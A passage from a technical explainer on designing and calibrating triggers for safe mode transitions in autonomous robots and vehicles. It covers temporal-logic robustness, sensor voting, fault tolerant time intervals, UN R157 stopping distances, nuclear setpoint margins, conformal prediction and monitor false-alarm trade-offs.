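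STL also gives each formula a *robustness value*, which measures how far the signal is from satisfying or violating it. For "v < 60" the value is 60 − *v*. "Historically" takes the minimum over the interval, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive value means that the formula is true and a negative value that it is false, while zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains. Here is the calculation for seven readings:

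| Time (s) | v (m) | 60 − v | Robustness of H[0,2] (v < 60) | Trigger holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −10 | not enough readings | no |
| 1 | 58 | 2 | not enough readings | no |
| 2 | 55 | 5 | −10 | no |
| 3 | 61 | −1 | −1 | no |
| 4 | 57 | 3 | −1 | no |
| 5 | 54 | 6 | −1 | no |
| 6 | 50 | 10 | 3 | yes |

If the reading at 3 seconds had been 59 m, the trigger would have held then. The single reading of 61 m delays it by three seconds, long enough for the robot to travel 4.5 m into a 6 m road. The robustness value of −1 shows that the signal missed the threshold by a metre, which could easily be measurement error. A monitor that reports only true or false would not show this.

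The robustness value measures distance from the threshold, not time until the trigger. With a 60 m threshold, if visibility drops from 100 m to 20 m and stays there, the robustness stays at −40 until the last clear reading leaves the interval, then jumps to 40. The designer should also scale values in different units to a common range before combining them. Otherwise, the maximum for "visibility below 60 m or battery below 20%" compares metres with percentage points.

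The formula can miss patchy fog. If the readings repeat the pattern 55, 55, 61 m, visibility is below the limit two-thirds of the time, but the trigger condition is never met. A trigger based on accumulated time, such as "below 60 m in at least 15 of the last 30 readings", would catch this. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends STL to such requirements.

STL can also express the response. "Whenever the trigger holds, the robot is parked within 20 seconds" has the same form as an example by Ničković and Yamaguchi, in which one robot must move close to a given place within a set time whenever another comes too near. The monitor may need the full 20 seconds to reach a verdict, because the robot could still park in the last second. Their library delays the verdict on such formulas until the data are available. This delay is acceptable when checking a response, but a trigger that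 has to act immediately should refer only to the past and present.

Some conditions can stay undecided forever. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) use monitors that output true, false or inconclusive in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*. "The operator eventually replies" can never be found false, since a reply might always arrive later. A 60-second deadline makes it decidable. They also warn that by the time a monitor recognises an imminent violation, the system may be unable to avoid it, so a trigger usually has to fire some time before the hazard occurs.

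Computing power rarely limits this kind of monitoring. In Ničković and Yamaguchi's tests on a laptop, the faster version of their library took 0.14 milliseconds per update for an interval of 100 readings.

### Combining triggers and resolving conflicts

An any-of rule starts the transition when at least one condition holds, and an all-of rule starts it only when every condition holds. An any-of rule reduces missed transitions but increases false ones, and an all-of rule does the opposite. The lander might have survived its false touchdown signal if its computer had used an all-of rule that also required a low altitude reading.

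Voting is a compromise. Suppose three sensors each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, in both fog and clear air, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses fog | Reports fog in clear air |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3.0% | 0.0001% |

The excellent result for two-out-of-three voting depends on the sensors making errors independently. If a film of water makes all three sensors miss the fog once in every 1,000 foggy readings, the miss rate rises to about 0.13% for two-of-three and 0.1% for any-of, which is a thousand times the any-of rate in the table. Adding more sensors of the same type wouldn't help much, but a different type of sensor might.

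The specification must also state whether voting comes before or after the duration check. Suppose a two-of-three rule requires fog for three seconds, and sensors A and B report fog in the first second, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third. Voting on each reading gives three seconds of fog in a row, so the trigger condition is met. Checking each sensor for three readings in a row before voting gives no votes for fog. If one sensor fails, the rule needs only one of the remaining two to report fog when the missing reading counts as fog, and both when it counts as clear air.

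Separate triggers can also require different responses. The conflict is easy to resolve when the responses can be ranked by strength, because the strongest can replace the weaker ones. The braking system that Gautham and colleagues studied, for example, goes from a warning through two stages of partial braking to full braking. The conflict is harder to resolve if fog requires the robot to finish its crossing while an overheating motor requires it to stop at once. A sensible rule might be that clearing the road takes priority on a crossing unless the motor is on fire, and that stopping takes priority everywhere else.

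Without such a rule, the outcome may depend on which command arrives last. Leveson and Thomas note that a control diagram can reveal flaws such as conflicting commands to the same component with no way to detect or resolve the conflict. Ten triggers form only 45 pairs, so a team can review every pair, but not every larger combination.

Even when a trigger works correctly, the response can also create a new hazard because of what is nearby. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone that must land in place when it loses its wireless connection, and could land on a delivery robot. One of the paper's solutions is to confine landings to designated zones on roofs.

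The monitor can also fail. If it sends a message only when it detects fog, the mode manager can't distinguish a dead monitor from clear air. In a safer design, the monitor has to confirm every second that visibility is sufficient, and the mode manager withdraws permission after, say, three missed confirmations in a row. Each confirmation needs to include the time of the underlying measurement, or a frozen monitor could keep sending its last good value. The system should be able to carry out its default response without the failed monitor. The robot can drive slowly to the side of the pavement without a visibility estimate, but a drone that lands when it loses its connection still has to detect what is below it.

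### Why the list stays open

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Every unsafe command would then fit one of the types, but the analyst could still miss situations in which a command is unsafe. Ten environmental factors with five values each already give nearly ten million combinations, and the analyst may have left out an eleventh factor. Proving the list of triggers complete would require an independent list of all hazardous conditions, which the analyst doesn't have. Tests can reveal a missing trigger but can't prove that none is missing. Hawkins and colleagues accept this limit for operation outside the domain, where people can analyse only what they can imagine. ISO likewise allows for unknown weaknesses and devotes a separate clause to evaluating unknown scenarios.

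A catch-all trigger detects an effect that many causes share. Ničković and Yamaguchi's library, for example, can monitor whether a robot's actual speed stays close to its commanded speed. Ice, floodwater, a broken drive belt or someone lifting the robot could all make the two speeds differ, so the designer doesn't have to foresee each cause. But the trigger doesn't identify the cause, so it can only lead to a general response, such as slowing down and calling the operator. It also misses hazards that don't make the speeds differ, such as fog.

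Another kind of catch-all lists the permitted conditions instead of the dangerous ones. Hawkins and colleagues mention a tumour-finding system whose training data makes it suitable only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A rule that permits only those ages stops the system for a 50-year-old, even if nobody thought about such patients. But such a rule protects only against the factors it checks, so this one would not stop the system if the images came from an unfamiliar scanner.

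Bakirtzis and colleagues propose revising the list of permitted uses and contexts throughout a system's life. Testing moves from the laboratory to closely supervised trials in difficult real conditions, and then to monitored operation. It can return to an earlier stage when something unexpected happens. Their drone might first fly in suburbs, where it rarely loses its connection, and only later in cities, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. If a trial reveals a hazard that no trigger detects, the designers can add one or, if they can't find anything measurable to base it on, remove that context from the list.

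## Setting thresholds from time, distance and measurement error

After writing a precise trigger, a designer still has to justify the number in it. The robot's 60 m threshold came from the time it needs to cross a road. Most thresholds similarly come from comparing how long the transition takes with how soon someone could get hurt.

### The time budget

A transition protects people only if

detection time + decision time + handover time + manoeuvre time < time to harm

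Detection time starts when the dangerous condition begins, not at the first bad reading. Fog may arrive just after a reading, so the robot's rule of three bad readings can take almost three seconds to detect it, rather than two. Decision time is how long the software needs to choose a response. Handover time is how long a person or a backup controller needs to take control, and is zero for a robot that parks itself. Manoeuvre time lasts until the system reaches its end state.

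Deliberate waiting can take up most of the detection time. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports measurements in which a robot's safety system detected a hung processor in about 2 ms but took 2,010 ms to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a 2,000 ms threshold to filter out brief disturbances. A faster computer could have saved at most 10 ms. In *AVD* (2026), a design for a remotely operated wheelchair, the main controller sends a signal every 100 ms, and the safety controller disables the motors after five missed signals. This sets the detection time at about half a second, but the designers have only specified this response and not yet validated it.

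Decision time needs measuring too. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a state machine that ran every 20 ms and should have reached its error state in one cycle, but took two because of a programming mistake. The extra 20 ms hardly matters in a car, but the same mistake in software that runs once a second would delay the robot's change of state by a full second.

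It is harder to choose a value for a delay that varies. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls a fixed worst case too pessimistic and the average unsafe. It recommends a probabilistic bound, meaning a time that the software exceeds no more often than the safety goal allows.

### The fault tolerant time interval

For faults, the right-hand side of the inequality is what ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, calls the *fault tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts this definition and adds that the protective mechanism does not act during this time. Texas Instruments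 likens the interval to the "process safety time" of IEC 61508, a general functional-safety standard.

The left-hand side is the *fault handling time interval*. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), it is the time to detect and confirm the fault plus the time to reach a safe state, so a persistence setting counts towards it. Running a function on a central computer instead of spreading it over many components shortens the interval but creates a single point of failure.

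Simple kinematics can give a first estimate of the interval, and *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) uses this approach for commercial trucks. Suppose a car's steering freezes at 130 km/h while the car points one degree away from its lane's direction. The car drifts sideways at 0.63 m/s, so if it starts 0.9 m from the lane marking, it reaches the marking after 1.4 seconds. A driver with ten seconds to respond can't prevent that, and neither can braking to a stop, which takes nine seconds at 4 m/s².

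A second steering channel could take control in time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) accepts continued operation as a safe state if the integrity of the remaining system matches the hazard, and requires the whole switch-over to fit within the interval. If detection takes half a second, the second channel would have 0.9 seconds to take control and straighten the car. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes applying the same limit to automated vehicles in general. It also proposes that testers separately record when the vehicle detects the fault, starts the fallback and reaches the minimal risk condition, which would show which step was too slow if the vehicle misses its limit.

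The end of the interval is less clear than its start. In the steering example, the hazardous event could be crossing the marking, after 1.4 seconds, or touching a car in the next lane, which takes twice as long if that car is also 0.9 m from the marking. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify and divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how, and that current practice relies on subjective judgement. Jones and colleagues propose calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100 from distance, relative speed, visibility and other factors. Engineers inject a fault, measure the time until the score passes a threshold and take the shortest time across the tests. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but other engineers can see the choice and apply it to other cars.

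Although this interval does not formally cover fog, which is not a fault, the same inequality applies, with time measured from when visibility leaves the safe range.

### A planned road exit

The rule for motorway exits in UN Regulation No. 157 fits the same inequality. Detection takes no time, because the car knows where the exit is. The ten-second wait is the handover time, and braking to a stop is the manoeuvre time. A car travelling at *v* metres per second covers 10*v* metres during the wait and *v*²/(2 × 4) metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the demand must come at least

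10*v* + *v*²/8 metres

before the exit.

| Speed | Ten-second wait | Braking at 4 m/s² | Latest point for the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m before the exit |
| 90 km/h | 250 m | 78 m | 328 m |
| 110 km/h | 306 m | 117 m | 422 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

When the response itself changes the time to harm, it is safer to calculate in metres than in seconds. At 130 km/h, waiting and braking take 19 seconds, but a car 524 m from the exit would reach it in 14.5 seconds at full speed, so the same calculation in seconds wrongly suggests that the car cannot stop in time. Braking delays the car's arrival. A car that brakes evenly to a standstill covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed, so nine seconds of braking use up only 4.5 of the 14.5 seconds.

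The formula assumes constant speed during the wait, then immediate full braking at a constant rate. The car may slow down during the wait, which shortens the distance, but most other departures from these assumptions lengthen it. If the brakes take a second to build up to 4 m/s², the car needs another 18 m at 130 km/h. If a slippery road allows only 2 m/s², the car needs 687 m in total. A lane change also adds distance, because the regulation normally delays the change until three seconds into the manoeuvre and limits braking to 2 m/s² during a change into a regular lane. If the change takes five seconds, the car needs about 48 m more. The 524 m is therefore a minimum, and the manufacturer should add an allowance for these effects and for errors in the car's estimate of its position.

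Tyres also affect the braking assumption. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) reproduces a session report in which the French expert said the group amending the regulation had not discussed decelerations or tyre performance. He pointed out that owners replace tyres during a vehicle's life and that performance varies, for instance with winter tyres.

### What the detection-range table implies

For obstacles that nobody planned, the United Nations regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed and bases it on a deceleration of 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance, *v*²/10, shows how much time this leaves for everything else:

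| Top speed | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Required detection range | Time left at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 km/h | 28 m | 46 m | 1.1 s |
| 70 km/h | 38 m | 50 m | 0.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 49 m | 60 m | 0.5 s |
| 90 km/h | 63 m | 75 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | 90 m | 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | 110 m | 0.5 s |
| 120 km/h | 111 m | 130 m | 0.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 150 m | 0.5 s |

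From 90 to 130 km/h, the required range is thus roughly the braking distance plus half a second of travel. The regulation's figures imply this half-second, though the text doesn't mention it. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, so the half-second has to cover any further checks and the build-up of braking force. It leaves no time for a driver to respond, and at 130 km/h the vehicle would travel 72 m during a two-second filter against false alarms.

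The 5 m/s² is also an assumption about the vehicle's brakes. The regulation covers buses as well as cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an entry on a proposal to include heavy vehicles, gives 5 m/s² as the minimum service-brake performance that UN Regulation No. 13 requires of buses and lorries. A bus that just meets this minimum cannot brake any harder if it recognises an obstacle late.

### From a safety limit to a trip setpoint

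The calculations so far treat every measurement as exact. Engineers of nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when a quantity such as pressure passes a *trip setpoint*, have a standard method of allowing for measurement errors. Many plants had found their setpoints out of compliance, and the industry began work on the standard in the mid-1970s in response to large numbers of incident reports (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2000). Some plants had chosen a setpoint equal to the limit in their operating licence, which left no apparent margin for drift (ISA, *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation*, 2018).

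*Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011) describes the method for the mPower reactor design. The method uses four levels. The *safety limit* protects the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. The *analytical limit* is the value by which protection must start for the reactor to stay within the safety limit, given delays such as the time to insert the control rods. The *limiting trip setpoint* also allows for measurement error, and the *nominal trip setpoint* adds a discretionary margin.

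The same levels apply to a car at 60 km/h that monitors its own detection range in fog. If the range drops below 28 m, braking at 5 m/s² can't stop the car in time for a blocked lane. The regulation's table gives 46 m, which also allows time to respond, so it can serve as the analytical limit. Suppose the car's estimate of its range has two independent errors, up to 4 m from the sensor and up to 3 m from the software that interprets it. Independent errors seldom reach their extremes together and in the same direction, so engineers combine them in *quadrature*, as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives √(4² + 3²) = 5 m. The trip should therefore be set at 46 + 5 = 51 m.

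| Level | Reactor pressure (danger when it rises) | Detection range at 60 km/h (danger when it falls) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Above 1,047 psi | 28 m |
| Analytical limit | 1,047 psi | 46 m |
| Limiting trip setpoint | 1,015.6 psi | 51 m |
| Nominal trip setpoint | 960.6 psi | 55 m, with an optional 4 m |

Arnholt's example combines seven errors, ranging from 0.55 to 27.5 psi, into a single error of 31.4 psi. He then subtracts a further 55 psi as margin, partly to avoid needless shutdowns. That reason is hard to follow, because a lower setpoint is closer to normal operating pressure and makes needless shutdowns more likely.

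*Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021) endorses the 2018 edition of the ISA standard. That edition requires engineers to be 95% confident that the interval they state for each random error covers 95% of cases. If they use the largest of a set of measured errors as a one-sided bound, they need 59 independent measurements, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Fifty-nine readings from the same foggy morning would not count as independent. If there are too few data, the standard requires a documented bounding estimate instead.

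The measurements must also be made in the conditions where the trigger matters. Arnholt treats errors in the heat and radiation of an accident separately from those in normal operation. Similarly, a car's measurement error in clear air is a poor predictor of its error in fog.

There is disagreement about how much risk should remain at the setpoint. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% of errors on the dangerous side. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, objected to a 2014 draft guide, which it read as allowing no more than 2.5%. In the car example, allowing 5% would move the trip point by less than a metre if the errors follow a normal distribution.

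### When quadrature is wrong

Adding errors in quadrature gives too small an allowance when they have a common cause. If water on the lens produces both the 4 m and the 3 m error, they rise together and the allowance is 7 m, which puts the trip at 53 m. If the errors are only partly correlated, with coefficient *ρ*, the combined error is √(4² + 3² + 2*ρ* × 4 × 3), or 6.1 m when *ρ* is 0.5. Arnholt's method adds dependent errors directly.

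Engineers also need to add a *bias* directly. A bias is an error that always has the same sign. If the software always overestimates the detection range by 2 m, the trip moves from 51 m to 53 m. Recalibrating the software would be better, because it can remove a known bias. If engineers know the size of a bias but not its sign, they have to assume the dangerous direction.

Both figures must also cover the same percentage of errors. If the 4 m covers 95% of errors but the 3 m is a single standard deviation, which covers 68%, the second figure has to double to 6 m before the two can be combined, giving an allowance of 7.2 m.

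Drift is harder to classify. The NRC describes a debate about a sensor that may drift by 0.25% of its span every six months and runs for 24 months between calibrations. Adding the four periods directly gives 1%, and quadrature gives 0.5%. Quadrature is right if the drift in each period is independent of the last, but a sensor that is slowly wearing out may drift in the same direction every time. A footnote in the ISA standard, which the NRC quotes, notes that the cautious choice depends on the purpose. A large estimate is cautious when setting a trip, but a small one is cautious when testing whether a sensor still works properly, because a generous tolerance could hide deterioration.

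Successive delays always add directly, because they are not errors. A three-second detection followed by a four-second manoeuvre takes seven seconds, not the five that quadrature would give. Only the random variation around each delay can be combined in quadrature.

Delay and error both use up the same margin when the measured quantity keeps changing. The threshold then has to be

limit + rate of change × delay + measurement error

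The robot's visibility limit is 60 m and its threshold is 75 m, which gives a margin of 15 m. If fog reduces visibility by 2 m every second, a three-second detection delay uses 6 m of that margin and leaves 9 m for errors in the visibility estimate. If visibility falls by 5 m every second, the same delay uses all 15 m and leaves no room for error.

### Thresholds that vary with speed and conditions

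A car with a fixed threshold of 150 m would demand a takeover in light haze even in a 60 km/h queue, where 46 m is enough. The regulation therefore lets the threshold vary. Under it, the manufacturer declares a top speed for the best conditions, and the system selects a maximum speed for current conditions, which it must lower when its detection range or braking ability falls.

Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the highest permissible speed for a detection range *R*, an available deceleration *a* and a response time *t*:

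*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*

With a range of 75 m, a response time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the permissible speed is 90 km/h, as in the regulation's table. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², it is 71 km/h. The car could often slow down instead of handing over control, and hand over only if the permissible speed became too low for the road.

The regulation's minimum following distance also increases with speed. For cars, it rises from 2 m at 7.2 km/h (a 1.0-second gap) to 26.7 m at 60 km/h (a 1.6-second gap). Buses need a gap of up to 2.4 seconds.

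A variable threshold depends on more measurements, each with its own error. If a car travelling at 130 km/h underestimates its speed by 1 m/s, it calculates a required detection range that is almost 8 m too short. The car also has to estimate how slippery the road is, often before it has braked hard enough to find out. If it has no valid estimate, it should assume a slippery road. A few fixed speed bands may be easier to test than a continuous formula, but they add some unnecessary caution within each band. If a backup controller takes over, the designer can instead derive the threshold from the states in which that controller can still keep the system safe.

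### The cost of excessive margin

Excessive margin makes the system less useful. If a manufacturer adds 20 m to the required detection range, a car whose sensors reach 150 m may be limited to 120 km/h instead of 130. In fog, the same 20 m causes extra handovers, which carry their own risks. The acceptable number of extra handovers depends on how much harm a missed transition could cause.

Separate allowances can also add up unnoticed. If Arnholt had added his seven errors directly, the allowance would have been 51.8 psi, and the nominal setpoint would have fallen from 960.6 to about 940 psi. A reactor whose pressure normally reaches 940 psi would then have no *operating margin*, the gap that prevents ordinary fluctuations from shutting it down. Reserves add up the same way in a time budget when the sensor, software and brake teams each add their own to their worst case. It helps if each team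 reports its delay without a reserve and one person sets the margin for the whole budget.

Reducing the largest error is usually the easiest way to gain room. In Arnholt's example, halving the 27.5 psi allowance for environmental effects would cut the combined error from 31.4 to 20.4 psi. Eliminating the five smallest errors would reduce it by only 0.6 psi.

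## Detecting the condition: missed and false transitions

Even a threshold with the right margin depends on a monitor, whose mistakes can cause missed or false transitions. A better monitor reduces both errors, but with any given monitor a designer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

### What a monitor compares

The simplest monitor is a range check, which compares a reading with the values that are physically possible. A visibility of minus 5 m, for example, means something has broken. In a self-check, a component processes a test signal and compares its result with the known answer. Both checks need few resources and seldom raise false alarms, but neither detects a wrong reading of 80 m in thick fog, because 80 m is an ordinary value.

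A cross-check can catch a wrong reading by comparing it with a second source. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car in which one monitor compares the outputs of different AI perception models. When the models disagree, the monitor can't identify which is wrong, and when they all miss the same pedestrian, it detects no disagreement. A second monitor flags scenes unlike those in the training data, either because they contain a new kind of object or because a familiar object behaves in an unfamiliar way. Both monitors worked in first trials, but the assessment covered each one separately and was qualitative, so it gives no error rates.

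The second monitor is an *out-of-distribution detector*. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes one for rescue drones that would compare attributes of the current scene, such as weather and light, with those of the training images. If the training images contained no snow, a drone that spots a possible victim in snow would ask its operator before acting. The researchers had not yet implemented the design. An unfamiliar scene also isn't necessarily dangerous. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, since a system can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and some familiar ones badly.

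A monitor can also use the system's own confidence if that confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that the system is right about 90% of the objects it identifies with 90% confidence. A system that is calibrated in one set of conditions may not be in another. Abraham and colleagues point out that a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence when the scene differs from its training data.

### Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

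*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a known false alarm rate for any kind of score. Suppose engineers record the highest error score in each of a robot's 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 values. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the threshold, which is a false alarm rate of 5% per run.

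*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task to set a threshold with a target false alarm rate of 5%. Nineteen is the smallest number of runs that can support a 5% target, and a 1% target needs at least 99. The 5% is an average over all possible sets of 19 runs, and about 14% of those sets (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135) produce a threshold with a true false alarm rate above 10%.

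*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires the calibration runs and the later runs to be independent and to come from the same distribution. This is a problem for a monitor meant to detect changed conditions, because even a harmless change in the operating theatre's lighting can raise the false alarm rate well above 5%.

The method also gives no guarantee about missed transitions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates on successful runs only, so nobody has to collect failures first. But a score of random noise would meet the same false-alarm guarantee, raising an alarm in 5% of successful runs and about 5% of failed ones.

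The same paper calls a single threshold based on each run's maximum score simple but conservative. If a robot's score normally peaks when it grasps an object, that peak sets the threshold for the whole run, and a smaller anomaly earlier goes undetected. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) avoids this with a threshold that varies during the run. But it omits the correction for a limited number of calibration runs, so it treats its error level as approximate.

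Detection speed needs to be interpreted as carefully as accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can have a short detection time without being useful, for instance if it raises an alarm at the start of every run.

### A robot that forecasts its own success

The monitors described so far detect current problems. A robot can also estimate whether it will still complete its task, which is closer to what a supervisor needs to know. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested a robot that simulates the rest of its journey ten times to calculate its confidence that it will arrive before a deadline. Each assessment took 46 seconds on average, too long to repeat continuously, so they added a fast check to decide when a new one was worthwhile.

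The fast check takes 3 milliseconds and compares the robot's position with the position the simulations predicted. Its result is the *surprise index*, the probability of a position at least as unlikely as the observed one. Suppose the simulations predict that the robot has travelled 4 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m, but it has stopped at 2 m. Under a normal distribution, the probability of being two or more standard deviations from the mean is about 0.046, so the index would fall below a threshold of 0.05 and trigger a new assessment. The robot calculates the index for each coordinate and uses the lowest.

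The researchers ran 20 trials in each of three conditions, first in simulation and then with a real robot. The table gives the average index.

| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the robot's model includes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An unexpected obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is right in both columns, but the robot's motion was much less surprising, given its predictions, on the real sandbags than on the simulated rough ground. If the threshold were set at 0.5 from the simulation, the average value for the sandbags would not trigger a change. The first row also shows that the predictions were too vague, because with accurate predictions the index for one coordinate would average 0.5, and the lowest of several would average less. The researchers set a minimum spread for the predictions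 in their threshold experiments, which may explain the high values. Vague predictions cause few false triggers, but the robot has to stray further before the check responds.

Conlon and colleagues also compared seven thresholds in simulation. Higher thresholds triggered more assessments, which kept the robot's confidence more accurate but took more computing time. In ten live demonstrations with a threshold of 0.05, a cardboard box blocked the robot, the check triggered, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor then steered it around the box and, after a new assessment, let it continue alone. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations don't show how well other people would understand the reports. The robot had also already stopped, so it had time to wait for each assessment.

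### The cost rule

Designers need a principle for choosing how sensitive a monitor should be. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is present, given everything the monitor has measured. Let *C*_miss be the cost of staying in the current mode when the hazard is present, and *C*_false the cost of changing mode when it is absent. Staying costs *p* × *C*_miss on average, and changing costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Changing is cheaper when

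*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a missed transition and a false one are equally bad, the system should change mode when the probability that the condition holds is above 50%. The delivery robot's threshold in fog is 0.1% because a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

The rule assumes that the transition always prevents the harm. If a handover succeeds only half the time, it prevents half of *C*_miss, and the robot's limit would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. If a needless handover could itself cause a crash, *C*_false rises, and so does the limit.

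The rule also needs a real probability, not just any score between 0 and 1, and very low limits require more precision than many monitors have. Ten simulated journeys, for example, can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from no risk. Even a task with a 10% chance of failure would succeed in all ten 35% of the time.

Designers who consider only missed transitions or only false ones can end up with a dangerous system. Abraham and colleagues describe the Uber crash of March 2018, when a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The car detected her six seconds before the crash but determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before. Uber had disabled emergency braking in these circumstances to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior" and had not designed the system to alert the human driver. The company had thus reduced false transitions without providing another response to a real hazard.

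### Choosing a point on the curve

Each threshold gives a monitor a detection rate and a false alarm rate. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for all thresholds. The monitor never triggers at the bottom left corner and always triggers at the top right. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, whereas a better monitor has a curve closer to the top left corner.

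Xiong and colleagues provide two points on such a curve for RiskMonitor, a small neural network that reads the internal outputs of a driving planner and predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision. They tested it with four planners on recordings of real drives. The planners were not controlling the car, so a "collision" means that the planned path would have overlapped another road user. The monitor detected 33.6% to 54.0% of collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 70.9% to 83.9% with one every 30 seconds.

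The second setting thus detects roughly another third of the episodes but adds 90 false alarms an hour. It is worthwhile if

episodes per hour × 1/3 × *C*_miss > 90 × *C*_false

With one episode an hour, a miss would have to be more than 270 times as bad as a false alarm, and with one in 1,000 hours, more than 270,000 times as bad. In general, if a share *π* of all checks takes place during a hazard, the best setting is where the slope of the curve equals (1 − *π*) × *C*_false / (*π* × *C*_miss), where *C*_false and *C*_miss measure how bad a false alarm and a miss are. When hazards are rare, this slope is steep, so the best setting is near the bottom left of the curve, where the monitor seldom triggers.

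Both settings would be intolerable for handing control to a driver. One false alarm an hour might be acceptable, but the test, with about 50 minutes of driving, was too short to establish that rate.

Xiong and colleagues also used the monitor to trigger braking in a simulator that creates dangerous encounters with stationary, crossing and oncoming vehicles. The car braked to a standstill whenever the predicted risk was high, and the collision rate of one planner fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is strong evidence that the alarms come early enough to help, but because every scenario was dangerous, it doesn't show how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

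A detection rate also counts every missed error equally, however dangerous it is. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead measures *residual hazard*, the danger that remains with the monitor in place, alongside the availability lost to unnecessary interventions. On this measure, missing an error in a pedestrian's perceived position can count for more than missing one in a litter bin's.

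### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Suppose a hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours. The monitor detects it 99% of the time and causes one false transition every 100 hours. In 1,000 hours there will be 0.99 warranted transitions on average and 10 false ones, so only 0.99 / 10.99, or about 9%, are warranted. Perfect detection would barely change this figure. The false transition rate and the frequency of the hazard matter much more:

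| Hazard | False transitions | Share of transitions that are warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | One in 100 hours | 1% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | One in 100 hours | 9% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | One in 1,000 hours | 50% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | One in 10,000 hours | 91% |
| Once in 100 hours | One in 100 hours | 50% |

Only about 9% of the monitor's transitions are warranted, so each warranted one comes with about ten false ones. The monitor is still worth having if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false transition. But a person who receives eleven alarms, ten of them needless, may reasonably start to ignore them. The same calculation applies to classifiers that monitor AI agents for rare misbehaviour.

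Test results can hide this problem because tests usually contain far more hazards than normal use. For example, the surgical robot evaluation has 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. RiskMonitor's results also depend on how common collisions are in the data. At a threshold that catches half of all collisions, 95.0% of its alarms were correct in the simulator, where half of all samples led to collisions. On the recorded drives, where collisions were much rarer, between 46.5% and 63.1% were correct.

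The simulator result implies a false positive rate of about 2.7%. If only 1% of samples led to a collision, and the monitor kept the same false positive rate and still caught half of all collisions, about 16% of its alarms would be correct. A manufacturer should therefore publish the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, so that others can calculate what share of alarms would be correct on their own roads.

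### Requiring several positives in a row

*EvoEye* (2026), which tests monitors on Baidu's open-source Apollo driving system, sets thresholds for false positive rates of 1% and 5%. The number of false triggers at a given rate depends on how often the monitor checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 1% chance of a false positive, the monitor triggers falsely 360 times an hour on average.

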